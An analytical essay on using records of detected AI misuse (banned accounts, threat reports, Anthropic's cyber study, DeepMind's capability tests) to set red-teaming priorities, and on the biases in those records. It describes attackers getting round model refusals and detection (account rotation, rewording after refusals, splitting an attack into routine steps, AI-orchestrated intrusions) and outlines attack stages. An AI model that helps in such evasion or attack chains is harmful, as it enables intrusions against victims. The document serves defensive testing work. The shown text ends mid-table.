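# Using records of detected AI misuse to decide what to red-team, and the biases in those records

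## How misuse is detected and how test priorities are set

Companies that run large AI models monitor how people use them and ban some of those who use them for harm. This produces records of flagged requests, banned accounts and investigators' findings. Security staff call such data telemetry, and the part that concerns harm is misuse telemetry. The same companies also attack their own models to find weaknesses before outsiders do, but they cannot test everything. Misuse telemetry seems like a good guide to what to test next because it shows what real attackers tried, but it includes only the misuse that somebody noticed.

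### Red teaming and its limits

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for the side representing the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). The term then spread to computer security, and from there to AI companies.

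To red-team a language model, a tester might pose as a fraudster, ask the model for help with a scam, and reword the request when the model refuses. Many models are also protected by a classifier, an automated filter that flags or blocks requests or answers judged dangerous, and the tester tries to get past that too. The tester reports whatever worked to the developers, who retrain the model or adjust the filter.

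Feffer and colleagues reviewed six such exercises, on models including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and found that time, access or expertise limited each one. Crowdsourced testers had little time and could reach the model only through its programming interface. Hand-picked experts had more time, and sometimes a version of the model without its guardrails. When language models generated the attacks, computing power limited the testing, and the software that scored the answers was trained on datasets that covered only some kinds of offensive reply.

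Some testers with little time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there. Areas that take more skill to attack may have had no testing. This biases testing towards harms that are quick to elicit, even before any misuse data comes in. Faster automated attacks let testers do more in an hour, but testers still have to decide which harms to test.

Test priorities are the choices about which harms, attackers and techniques get a share of limited red-teaming effort. Feffer and colleagues want every red team to explain, among other things, why it put one vulnerability ahead of the others. Misuse telemetry can show that real people are trying an attack, which is a better reason to test it than convenience. That reason is incomplete, because a rare act that could kill thousands may deserve more testing than a common one that costs each victim fifty dollars.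 Security testers also disagree about whether tests should start from past incidents at all.

### From an act of misuse to a published case

A threat report is a company's public account of malicious use that it found and stopped. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse.

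A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, Central African Republic, used Anthropic's model Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into material for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The operator also used it to draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Although Anthropic monitors its service, it saw only part of the operation. The operator's reused templates suggested that most of the planning was done offline, before any request reached Claude. If the operator had run a freely downloadable model on a private computer, no AI company would have had any activity to record.

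Next, something has to draw attention to the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as its sources of leads. For services under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two routes, proactive detection systems and user reports. The Bangui operation came to light through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. It is one of nine influence operations that Anthropic describes, of which two came to light through outside tips, two through what the company calls internal detections, and five through its own investigations. The other tip came from OpenAI and concerned Kenya. Nine selected cases can't show how most misuse comes to light, but they do show that cases can enter the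 record without being flagged by a classifier, and that the record depends partly on what outsiders happen to be investigating.

An investigator then has to work out what the account was for. This is hard to tell from a single request, because a bulletin for a local radio station looks like journalism, and most of the Bangui content read as if an ordinary Central African reporter had written it. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an influence branch of Wagner that Russian foreign intelligence probably took over in late 2023. The company removed the account and the organisation behind it, built automated detections from the operation's behaviour patterns, and published the case.

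Few acts of misuse get that far. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed just 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were selected from a larger set because there was enough detail to sort the attackers' methods into categories. An attacker whose activity left little evidence could therefore be banned and still be missing from the analysis.

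The ban counts are hard to interpret as a measure of misuse. They cover breaches of any policy, including the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude, so a student connecting from an unsupported country counts as much as a ransomware gang. Some bans are also mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The nearly eightfold rise in six months, from 1.45 million bans to 11.4 million, could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection, or a drive against one kind of rule-breaking. It was probably a mixture, but the proportions can't be worked out from the totals.

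### What a count measures

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) generalize this point in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They argue that a raw count of incidents mixes three things: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely people use the systems (epidemiologists call this exposure), and how often harm occurs per unit of use. They write about public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news stories and not on companies' own data, but the same reasoning applies to records of detected misuse.

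Mengesha and colleagues give a worked example about American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in one public database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The team then estimated the underlying numbers from usage data and OpenAI's published figures. Conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which that could have happened rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The rate of harm therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%, even though the total rose. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Once the team allowed for uncertainty, its model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, but the database counts alone could not have supported even that tentative conclusion.

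An incident has to pass six steps to enter such a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system had a part in it, make a record that survives, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database's collectors then have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The biases at these steps multiply. If 90% of one kind of incident gets through each step, 53% reaches the database, compared with less than 2% of a kind for which only half gets through each step.

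Deliberate misuse is harder still, because attackers "declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, and failed attacks go unreported. Their method could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. A company with its own telemetry can count its users and requests, while outsiders have to guess. But it has no count of malicious attempts, which is the denominator that matters for misuse.

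For a company's records the whole chain reduces to a short formula:

recorded cases = attempts × detection probability × chance of being recorded

The detection probability is the chance that the company notices a given act of misuse. The last factor is the chance that a noticed act ends up in the record the reader is using, whether an internal file or a published report. The formula leaves out false alarms, which a real record also contains.

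Take two invented categories of misuse and set the last factor to 1, so that every detected act goes into the record.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Detection probability | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Recorded cases | 5,000 | 400 |
| Missed cases | 5,000 | 19,600 |

B is twice as common as A, but A appears in the record 12.5 times as often as B. This is entirely because A is 25 times as likely to be detected.

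Suppose a manager divides 100 days of red teaming between A and B in proportion to recorded cases. A gets about 93 days and B gets 7. Dividing the days in proportion to attempts would give A 33 and B 67. The two splits differ even though the manager's arithmetic is correct and the data contain no false entries.

Dividing the number of recorded cases by the detection probability corrects the distortion, so 400 cases at a probability of 0.02 give the original 20,000 attempts. This requires knowing the detection probability, and an error in it changes the estimate most when the probability is small. If the true figure for B could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04, the same 400 records could represent anywhere from 40,000 attempts, four times as many as for A, down to 10,000, the same number as for A. Companies can narrow the range with planted tests, which are simulated acts of misuse that they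 send through the normal service to see how many their detection catches.

Criminologists call offences that never enter official records the dark figure. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, credit the idea to Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss, writing in 1967, and apply it to AI. Their cases involve AI agents that broke rules on their own, not people misusing models, but the gaps they list are in the same sort of monitoring used to detect misuse. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts missed one of four incidents in which Claude models had reached real outside systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid concluded that their own collection of 18 incidents could not show how common such behaviour is, because an incident had to be both observed and disclosed to be included. Among their main sources,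 only the UK's AI Security Institute gave the total needed to calculate a rate, reporting unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

### Five distortions

Detection bias arises when some kinds of misuse are more likely to be noticed than others. Categories A and B show this bias in isolation. In practice, a request for working malware would probably stand out more than a request for a persuasive political post, since many people want such posts for ordinary reasons.

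Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a filter, such as attackers who left enough traces to be caught. It can occur within a single category. Suppose 2,000 of B's 20,000 attempts are by careless people, whom the company catches 15% of the time, and 18,000 are by careful people, whom it catches about once in 180 attempts. The record still holds 400 cases, but 300 of them come from careless people, who made only a tenth of the attempts. A red team that modelled its attacker on those cases would mostly prepare for careless people, when most attempts come from careful ones. There are signs of this bias in the published cases. The Iranian operators in Anthropic's report hid their location with foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections, then repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. Operators who didn't reveal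 such details would be harder to identify, and the report doesn't show how many there were.

Publication selection, the choice of which detected cases to describe in public, affects the last factor in the formula. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This is a reasonable way to warn other defenders, but it can distort counts of published cases. If a company published one in 1,000 of A's recorded cases because they are routine, and one in 20 of B's because they are new, the public would read about 5 cases of A and 20 of B. Those counts would put A and B in the right order only by accident, and the ratio between them would still be wrong.

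Attackers also change their tools, models or targets in response to what defenders do, which is called adversary adaptation. When Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Bangui operator, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Some activity may move out of a company's view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that an operator may use different AI models at different points in the work. A fall in one company's recorded misuse can therefore mean that the misuse has stopped or that it has moved to another platform.

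A feedback loop forms when past detections guide the search for misuse and that search produces more detections of the same kind. Ordinary good practice can create this loop. After the Bangui operation, Anthropic built automated detectors for operations that behave like it. These make similar operations more likely to be detected but don't change the odds for anything else, so the next set of records will probably contain more operations of that kind even if their true number stays flat. If the red team then sets its priorities from those records, its findings may be used to improve the same detectors again.

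Adaptation and feedback loops undermine the most natural remedy for biased records, which is to compare them over time. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a comparison can survive a biased source as long as the bias stays the same. If a company always catches 2% of some kind of misuse, a doubling of recorded cases means a doubling of attempts. Once attackers learn to hide, or detection improves for one category, that percentage changes, and the trend is as doubtful as the total.

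### The stages of a cyberattack

Comparing detection across kinds of misuse requires an agreed list of those kinds. Cybersecurity has the best developed one. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' observed tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some point in the attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has an identification number, so that different organisations can be sure they mean the same thing by, for example, phishing (T1566). The version that Guru and colleagues used has 14 tactics, which roughly follow the course of an attack.

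Before breaking in, an attacker finds out what systems an organisation runs and who works there (reconnaissance) and gets tools, accounts and servers ready (resource development). The attacker then breaks in, often with a stolen password or a deceptive email (initial access), runs code on the machine (execution), arranges a way back in (persistence), gains higher permissions (privilege escalation) and hides from security software (defence evasion). The next stages are stealing more passwords (credential access), mapping the network (discovery) and moving from one machine to the next (lateral movement). Towards the end, the attacker gathers valuable data (collection), directs the captured machines remotely (command and control) and copies the data out (exfiltration). The last stage is the damage, when the attacker destroys files or locks them until the victim pays (impact). Real attacks skip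 stages, repeat them and take them out of order.

The catalogue helps a company set priorities by letting it sort its misuse records and its red-team tests by the same techniques, then see where attackers have been active and testers have not. Because the catalogue lists only what has already been seen, it can miss new kinds of attack. Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 of their observations into it, but found no entry for an AI agent that carries an attack through many stages by itself, which was what distinguished the most dangerous attackers.

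Some stages of an attack are also likely to be more visible to an AI company than others. Code that disables security software looks suspicious, but a request to list the user accounts on a network could come from an attacker deep inside it or from a system administrator doing routine work. When the records show many attackers asking for malware and few asking for help with lateral movement, the reason may be that few attackers use AI that late in an attack, or that those who do are harder to tell apart from people doing their jobs.

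## What 832 banned accounts show about cyber misuse

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Of these, 560 used Claude to write malware, an early stage of an attack, and only 54 used it for a later stage, lateral movement inside a breached network. They also gave every account a risk score, and lateral movement was the technique most strongly associated with a high score. A red team that set its priorities by the number of accounts would spend its time on malware instead.

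### From account activity to technique counts

Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and its investigators. For each account, the company summarized the activity, picked out the attack techniques described in the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Any technique that a summary left out is missing from the data, even if it was plain in the original conversations.

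The 13,873 observations across 832 accounts average 16.7 per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. An observation therefore seems to record whether an account used a technique, not how many times. If so, someone who asked for malware once and someone who asked 500 times would add the same amount to the total. The study also treats each account as one attacker, so an operator who splits an attack between four accounts counts as four attackers, each with a narrower range of techniques.

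Most of the activity was preparation. Developing capabilities, a technique that includes malware development, appeared in 69% of accounts. About 65% of accounts used Claude to disguise files or code, 56% to collect data from a machine, and 55% to disable or tamper with security tools. Some form of defence evasion appeared in 84% of accounts. Late stages were much rarer. Impact and exfiltration each made up 2.8% of observations, privilege escalation 2.4% and lateral movement 0.7%. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude with the remote login services that intruders commonly use to move between machines. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage logins and permissions, were also rarer than their role in real intrusions would suggest.

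### A risk score that adds

The AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts, which Guru and colleagues set out as follows:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clearly the person meant harm, how skilled they were, what threat intelligence indicated about them, and what they did to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
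- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could help with the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents such as Claude Code, and direct access for programs, earn the most points because they can automate actions.
- **Impact (up to 30 points)** combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' views of the actual or possible consequences.

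Security teams usually estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack needs all three to succeed. If any one is zero, the risk is zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve defenders' attention, and for that purpose a zero can mislead. They describe a novice who experiments with a coding agent and ends up with a working exploit that can spread by itself. The novice has no malicious intent, so multiplication gives a risk of zero, even though the model has just supplied a weapon. They also describe a criminal who builds working malware with Claude but has no known victim yet. Multiplication gives zero here too, although this is when a company would most want to catch the misuse.

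Adding keeps both cases visible, at a price. Here are three invented accounts with the same total:

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with an accidental exploit | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Malware author with no known victim | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Intruder inside a company's network | 18 | 17 | 15 | 50 | 4,590 |

These accounts call for different tests, even though both total 50. The novice's case is a reason to check what the model produces when nobody asks for anything harmful, and the intruder's is a reason to check whether it will help with a live break-in. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

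Total scores can hide differences in the real data too. People who used only the chat interface scored about the same as people who used only coding agents, even though the formula gives extra points for coding agents. Either the interface adds very little to the score in practice, or the chat users scored higher on other parts of the formula.

### Frequency against severity

If a red team divided 100 tests among the tactics by share of observations, lateral movement would get 0.7 of a test, and privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact would get 8 between them. These four late stages would together receive fewer than 9 tests.

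Ranking attack techniques by frequency is an accepted method in cybersecurity. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, pools anonymous sightings from many organisations to work out which techniques attackers use most (*More threat informed in more ways with more defenders*, 2024). This makes sense for a hospital or a bank, since the most common technique is the one it is most likely to face. An AI company, by contrast, wants to know where its model's help makes attackers more dangerous, and attackers could manage almost as well without much of the help they request most often.

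The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security breaches by the American telecoms company Verizon, uses an earlier version of the same data, with 793 accounts. Verizon's analysts took each technique for which people had sought Claude's help and counted the known hacking tools that already perform it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. So most of these people were using Claude for things that existing tools could already do, though it may have let them work faster or with less skill. The help could still be harmful, but this is a reason not to treat a technique's popularity as a measure of uplift.

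Phishing, for example, accounted for 44% of the techniques for breaking into a network that people used Claude for, ahead of exploiting software vulnerabilities at 32%. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) shows the reverse order in actual breaches, with exploited vulnerabilities at 31% and phishing at 16%, the same share as the year before. If AI were making phishing much more successful against organisations, that share would probably have grown. (Verizon's data doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where AI may be helping.) A company that set its test priorities by the number of requests would put phishing first, even though AI-assisted phishing has had no visible effect on how organisations get breached.

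Multiplying each tactic's frequency by its average ARiES risk score hardly changes how many tests it gets. The 54 accounts with lateral movement had a mean score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. That ratio of 1.2 raises lateral movement from 0.7 of a test to 0.84. ARiES was not built to measure damage. A script that nobody runs and ransomware that shuts a hospital might differ a thousandfold in the harm they do, and a 100-point scale made by adding three capped parts can't represent a difference that large.

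What the red team needs is an estimate of the harm that the model adds per case:

priority = number of cases × average harm added per case

There are 560 cases of malware development and 54 of lateral movement, a ratio of 10.4 to 1. Lateral movement therefore deserves equal priority if Claude's help with it adds, on average, at least 10.4 times as much harm per case. That seems plausible, because many people who write malware never use it, whereas someone moving through a network is usually already inside it (though some will be practising on their own machines). This is a judgement, because neither the counts nor the scores measure the harm added.

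The link between lateral movement and high scores calls for caution. The difference in averages is under 10 points, and fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in Verizon's version reached the top two risk tiers, high and critical, so most of the 54 were almost certainly in the medium tier or below. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight. If asking for it adds points directly, that alone would raise those accounts' scores. The team did check for similar circularity with technical skill. When they removed skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and skill correlated only weakly with the remaining score (r = 0.28). Removing any points that come from lateral movement itself would show how much of the difference is due to the scoring.

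There is less evidence for the other techniques used to spot the most dangerous accounts. Remote login services, stolen passwords and hidden control pages on hacked servers were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. But fewer than 12 accounts used remote login services, so a few accounts more or less could change the ratio for that technique considerably.

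### Who got into the sample

Anthropic included only banned accounts with enough detail to identify their techniques, which probably favours certain kinds of attacker. Someone who takes Claude through a whole attack, from choosing a target to stealing the data, leaves much more to summarise than someone who asks three short questions about network commands. The median of 16 techniques per account is therefore likely to be too high for banned cyber accounts in general, let alone for all attackers who use Claude. The same filter may help explain why 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. A coding agent works through files and commands, so its sessions tend to show what someone did as well as what they asked about. Attackers may also just prefer coding agents. A red team has good reason to test coding agents either way, but it can't use the 80% figure to decide how to divide tests between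 agents and chat.

How well the records cover late-stage activity depends on what else the person asked for. Anthropic bans whole accounts, so if someone asks for malware and later for help moving through a network, the malware request may be what gets them detected, and the summary then includes the lateral movement too. Such people are as well represented as other malware writers. The records are likely to miss people who get their tools elsewhere and use Claude only once they are inside a network, asking questions that a system administrator might also ask. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many people are in this second group, and Anthropic may not know either.

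The company's classifiers help find the accounts and also supply part of the impact score. According to Verizon, the number of times an account triggered detection is one of the signals in its risk rating. If the classifiers are bad at detecting an attacker's methods, the attacker's account is less likely to enter the sample, and it may score too low even if an investigator finds it another way. So the scores can't serve as an independent check on the classifiers.

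Detection bias can hide attackers but not create them, so the records still show that at least 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement during the year, leaving aside mistakes in the summaries. The ratio of 54 to 560 is much weaker evidence, because each number could be too low by a different factor.

### Behaviour without a number

The operators of an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the highest score in the study, 100, although they used only 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more. Orchestration, which had no entry in version 18 of ATT&CK, set them apart. They had connected Claude Code to hacking tools so that it could carry an attack from one stage to the next and decide what to try along the way, while people stepped in only occasionally.

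A missing entry is a different problem from low detection probability. Anthropic had noticed the campaign, investigated it and understood how it worked, but information was lost when the campaign was sorted into categories. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* shows how this happens. When Claude Code searched a victim's database for user accounts with high privileges, MITRE labeled the event account discovery, just as it would if a person had typed the commands by hand. The agent's role appears only in a comment, so anyone who counts labels will miss it.

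It also means that the perfect fit between the 13,873 observations and ATT&CK is weak evidence that the catalogue was complete, because Guru and colleagues were looking for techniques they could match to it. The same limit applies to Verizon's finding that there were few rare techniques. Verizon acknowledges that "rare" means uncommon within ATT&CK, not new altogether.

Categories can mislead even when nothing is missing from them. Defence evasion was the largest tactic in the study, but on 28 April 2026, five weeks before the study came out, MITRE split it into two tactics, stealth and defence impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). A red team that gives each tactic an equal share of tests would now run twice as many tests on the same behaviour, even though attackers had not changed what they did. The comparison between malware and lateral movement also depends on how the catalogue is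 divided. Malware development appeared in ten times as many accounts as lateral movement, even though it is one narrow entry and lateral movement is an entire tactic with many techniques under it.

MITRE has since started to fill the gap. Version 20 of its catalogue includes new techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026). Outside evidence suggests that orchestration is not limited to one spectacular case. Trend Micro, a security company, identified two campaigns in which AI agents drove intrusions against governments and financial organisations in Latin America, the first beginning in late 2025. By the end of October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising organisations on responding to attackers who use agent-based frameworks to break in at machine speed. Both teams study attacks rather than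 one AI company's customers, so their evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's filters.

A list of techniques makes a poor list of tests. A model might refuse each of ten dangerous requests when a tester makes them separately, yet complete the attack when an agent breaks it into a hundred routine steps. A red team that tested each ATT&CK entry alone would miss this. Even for a single entry, one passed test doesn't establish much. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense studied 144 detection rules for Windows and found that matching them to ATT&CK did not show how deep or how good the coverage was. Matching red-team tests to ATT&CK surely has the same limitation.

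### From 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI in riskier ways, but they concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

For better detection to explain the whole rise, with no change in the attackers, accounts at medium risk or higher would have to become 2.54 times as likely to enter the sample, while low-risk accounts stayed as likely as before. Out of every 1,000 accounts in the first half, 335 were medium risk or higher and 665 were low risk. With that change in detection, the second half would have 851 riskier accounts for every 665 low-risk ones, so the riskier accounts would make up 56.1% of the total. An improvement that large, confined to one group, seems unlikely in one year, though it's possible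 at a company that was deliberately going after its worst offenders. A smaller improvement would still explain part of the rise.

More sensitive detection can also raise the risk scores, because classifiers would produce more hits for the same behaviour and hits feed into the rating. A more capable model could raise the scores too, since the vulnerability part depends on how much the model can help. In that case the danger would really have grown, even though attackers were asking for the same things as before.

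Small changes in scores matter here because almost the whole rise consists of accounts crossing the cutoff between low and medium, with hardly any accounts in the top tiers. For illustration, if scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of 6 points would move the share above the cutoff from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Guru and colleagues' second piece of evidence is a change in the requests themselves. Account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. One would expect this if attackers were using Claude deeper inside networks, but also if Anthropic got better at recognising people who do so. The changes are modest, and the team reports that the overall balance between early and late stages stayed stable all year. Lateral movement can't account for all of the rise in accounts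 at medium risk or above, although Guru and colleagues describe the growth as concentrated in the most harmful activities, including lateral movement. If the two halves contained equal numbers of accounts, the increase comes to about 94 accounts, and only 54 accounts used lateral movement in the whole year.

Some of the increase is probably real, given what Trend Micro and Google have seen from the outside, but the figures don't show how much. Anthropic could find out more by running the first half's detectors and scoring rules on the second half's activity. If the share still rose to near 56%, better detection would no longer be a good explanation. Until then, it would be a mistake to base a red-team budget on dangerous use growing 1.7-fold every six months.

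### What Anthropic changed, and what to test

Anthropic used the results mainly to improve detection and blocking. It expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores, and began developing signals for behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't cover well, such as an agent working through many steps by itself. These new detectors will also find more of the behaviour they were built to find. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, including requests for ransomware development and bulk data theft. It sends riskier work that both attackers and defenders do through a verification programme, so that legitimate security staff can continue. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before a wider release, comes closest to a change in red teaming. The company is also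 talking to MITRE about extending ATT&CK.

The data support a few test priorities quite well. One is to test complete attacks with coding agents, including the stages after the break-in, and to score the whole sequence as well as each request. Real attackers have carried out such attacks, and the successful ones do serious harm. Testers should also play unskilled attackers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled account holders used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a red team in which only the expert characters attempt the later stages would be assuming a difference between attackers that seems to be disappearing. Malware requests still need testing because they are so common, but much of that work can be automated and repeated with little effort for each new model.

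The low counts for cloud services and Active Directory don't justify leaving them out of testing. Both are standard targets in real intrusions, and attackers may not need AI for them, may use other models, or may make requests that Anthropic doesn't recognise. A few well-chosen tests would take little effort and show whether Claude would help. The fall in phishing doesn't justify cutting phishing tests either, since people may have moved that work to cheaper models without safeguards and could bring it back. Because the study included only accounts banned for cyber misuse, a company can't use it to decide whether to spend its next week of testing on hacking, fraud or biology.

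## Turning 12,000 recorded attempts into a set of cyber tests

Counts of banned accounts show what attackers ask a model for, but not how much the model helps them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked at how much time and money an attack takes and how much of that AI could save. They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and ended with 50 tests, which they ran on a Gemini model. The paper is the clearest published case of misuse records shaping a company's tests, and it is detailed enough to show which choices the records settled.

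### The price of an attack

Some attacks are rare because they are expensive. Finding a zero-day, which is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, can take an expert months. If a model did most of that work, groups that can't afford such attacks now could start making them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore want to track the cost of attacks in the way that economists track inflation, by pricing the same basket of goods again and again. Their basket holds typical cyberattacks, and the method has four stages:

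1. **Fill the basket.** Choose a set of attack chains, each of which follows one type of attack from the first research to the final damage.
2. **Find the bottlenecks.** Work out which parts of each chain cost the attacker most in time, money or skill.
3. **Test the model on the bottlenecks.** Measure how quickly and how reliably it can do that work, compared with a person or ordinary software.
4. **Score the savings.** Combine the results into an estimate of how far the model cuts the cost of each attack.

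This scheme, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack chain into seven steps. It starts with reconnaissance, as ATT&CK does. The attacker then prepares malicious code (weaponization), sends it (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation) and gains a lasting foothold (installation). The sixth step is command and control, and the seventh is the theft or damage (actions on objectives).

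Rodriguez and colleagues used three criteria to fill the basket: how often a type of attack occurs (prevalence), how much damage it can do (severity), and how much AI is likely to help with it. They ended up with seven types:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept traffic between two parties
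- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

They give no formula for trading one criterion against another, so another team with the same data could have filled the basket differently.

To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues went through breach records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They then asked ten offensive-security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Each expert estimated, for two attacks, the working days and expenses that each step would require if a moderately skilled Google specialist repeated the attack without AI. The researchers priced the labour at a salary of $500,000 and called a step a bottleneck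 if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

| Step | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

These shares limit how much AI can lower the cost of an attack by helping with any one step. Halving the cost of weaponization would reduce the cost of the average attack by about 18%, while halving the cost of installation would reduce it by 1.6%. A model could be very good at one step and still barely lower the total cost, which is a good reason to test the whole chain.

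The sample has only thirteen attacks, so a single one can move the averages. SolarWinds, in which spies reached their victims through a software supplier's updates, raises the average cost of the last step from $16,500 to $525,000. The table also uses a Google specialist as its yardstick. A beginner might never get past a step that such a specialist finishes in a day, so the table could miss the steps where AI helps beginners most.

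### Fifty puzzles for a 2025 model

All 50 tests were capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. In some, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. In others, it had to work without setting off security software, and in others still, it had to reach a goal across a simulated network. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

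Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is long out of date. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or used options that didn't exist, and when a standard approach failed, it tended to retry the same approach with small variations.

| Skill | Success rate | Challenges solved (inferred) |
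|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance and information gathering | 11.1% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

If each challenge belongs to one skill, the counts in the last column are the only whole numbers that fit all four rates and add up to 11 out of 50. The counts are so small that one more solved challenge would have doubled the rate for exploitation. The rates also pool easy and hard challenges, so a skill could look strong because its challenges were simple. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect something similar happened with operational security, whose challenges needed fewer long sequences of commands typed without error.

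The fourth stage of the method remained mostly a plan. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a chart of where the model might lower costs, but no figure for the dollars or days it saved on any attack. The chart also leaves out cross-site scripting, one of the seven types in the basket.

They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, where AI showed significant potential.

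The evidence for the second conclusion is uneven. For evasion and persistence, it comes from the 40% success rate in operational security. For reconnaissance, the model probably solved one challenge in nine, so the case depends on the misuse records, in which attackers often asked for this kind of help.

The cost estimates probably understate the case for more testing of evasion and persistence. Rodriguez and colleagues write that these skills matter mainly during installation and command and control, which the experts put at a combined 9.6% of an attack's cost. Halving the cost of both steps would save an attacker less than 5%, so they rank as weak candidates for more testing under the framework. But an attacker who gets caught during installation loses everything spent on the earlier steps, and a step-by-step estimate of working days leaves out that loss. Evasion is also part of the work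 of writing malware, which falls under weaponization, the most expensive step.

### Which choices came from the misuse records

The 12,000 attempts come first in the method, but other evidence settled many of the later choices.

| Choice | Where it came from |
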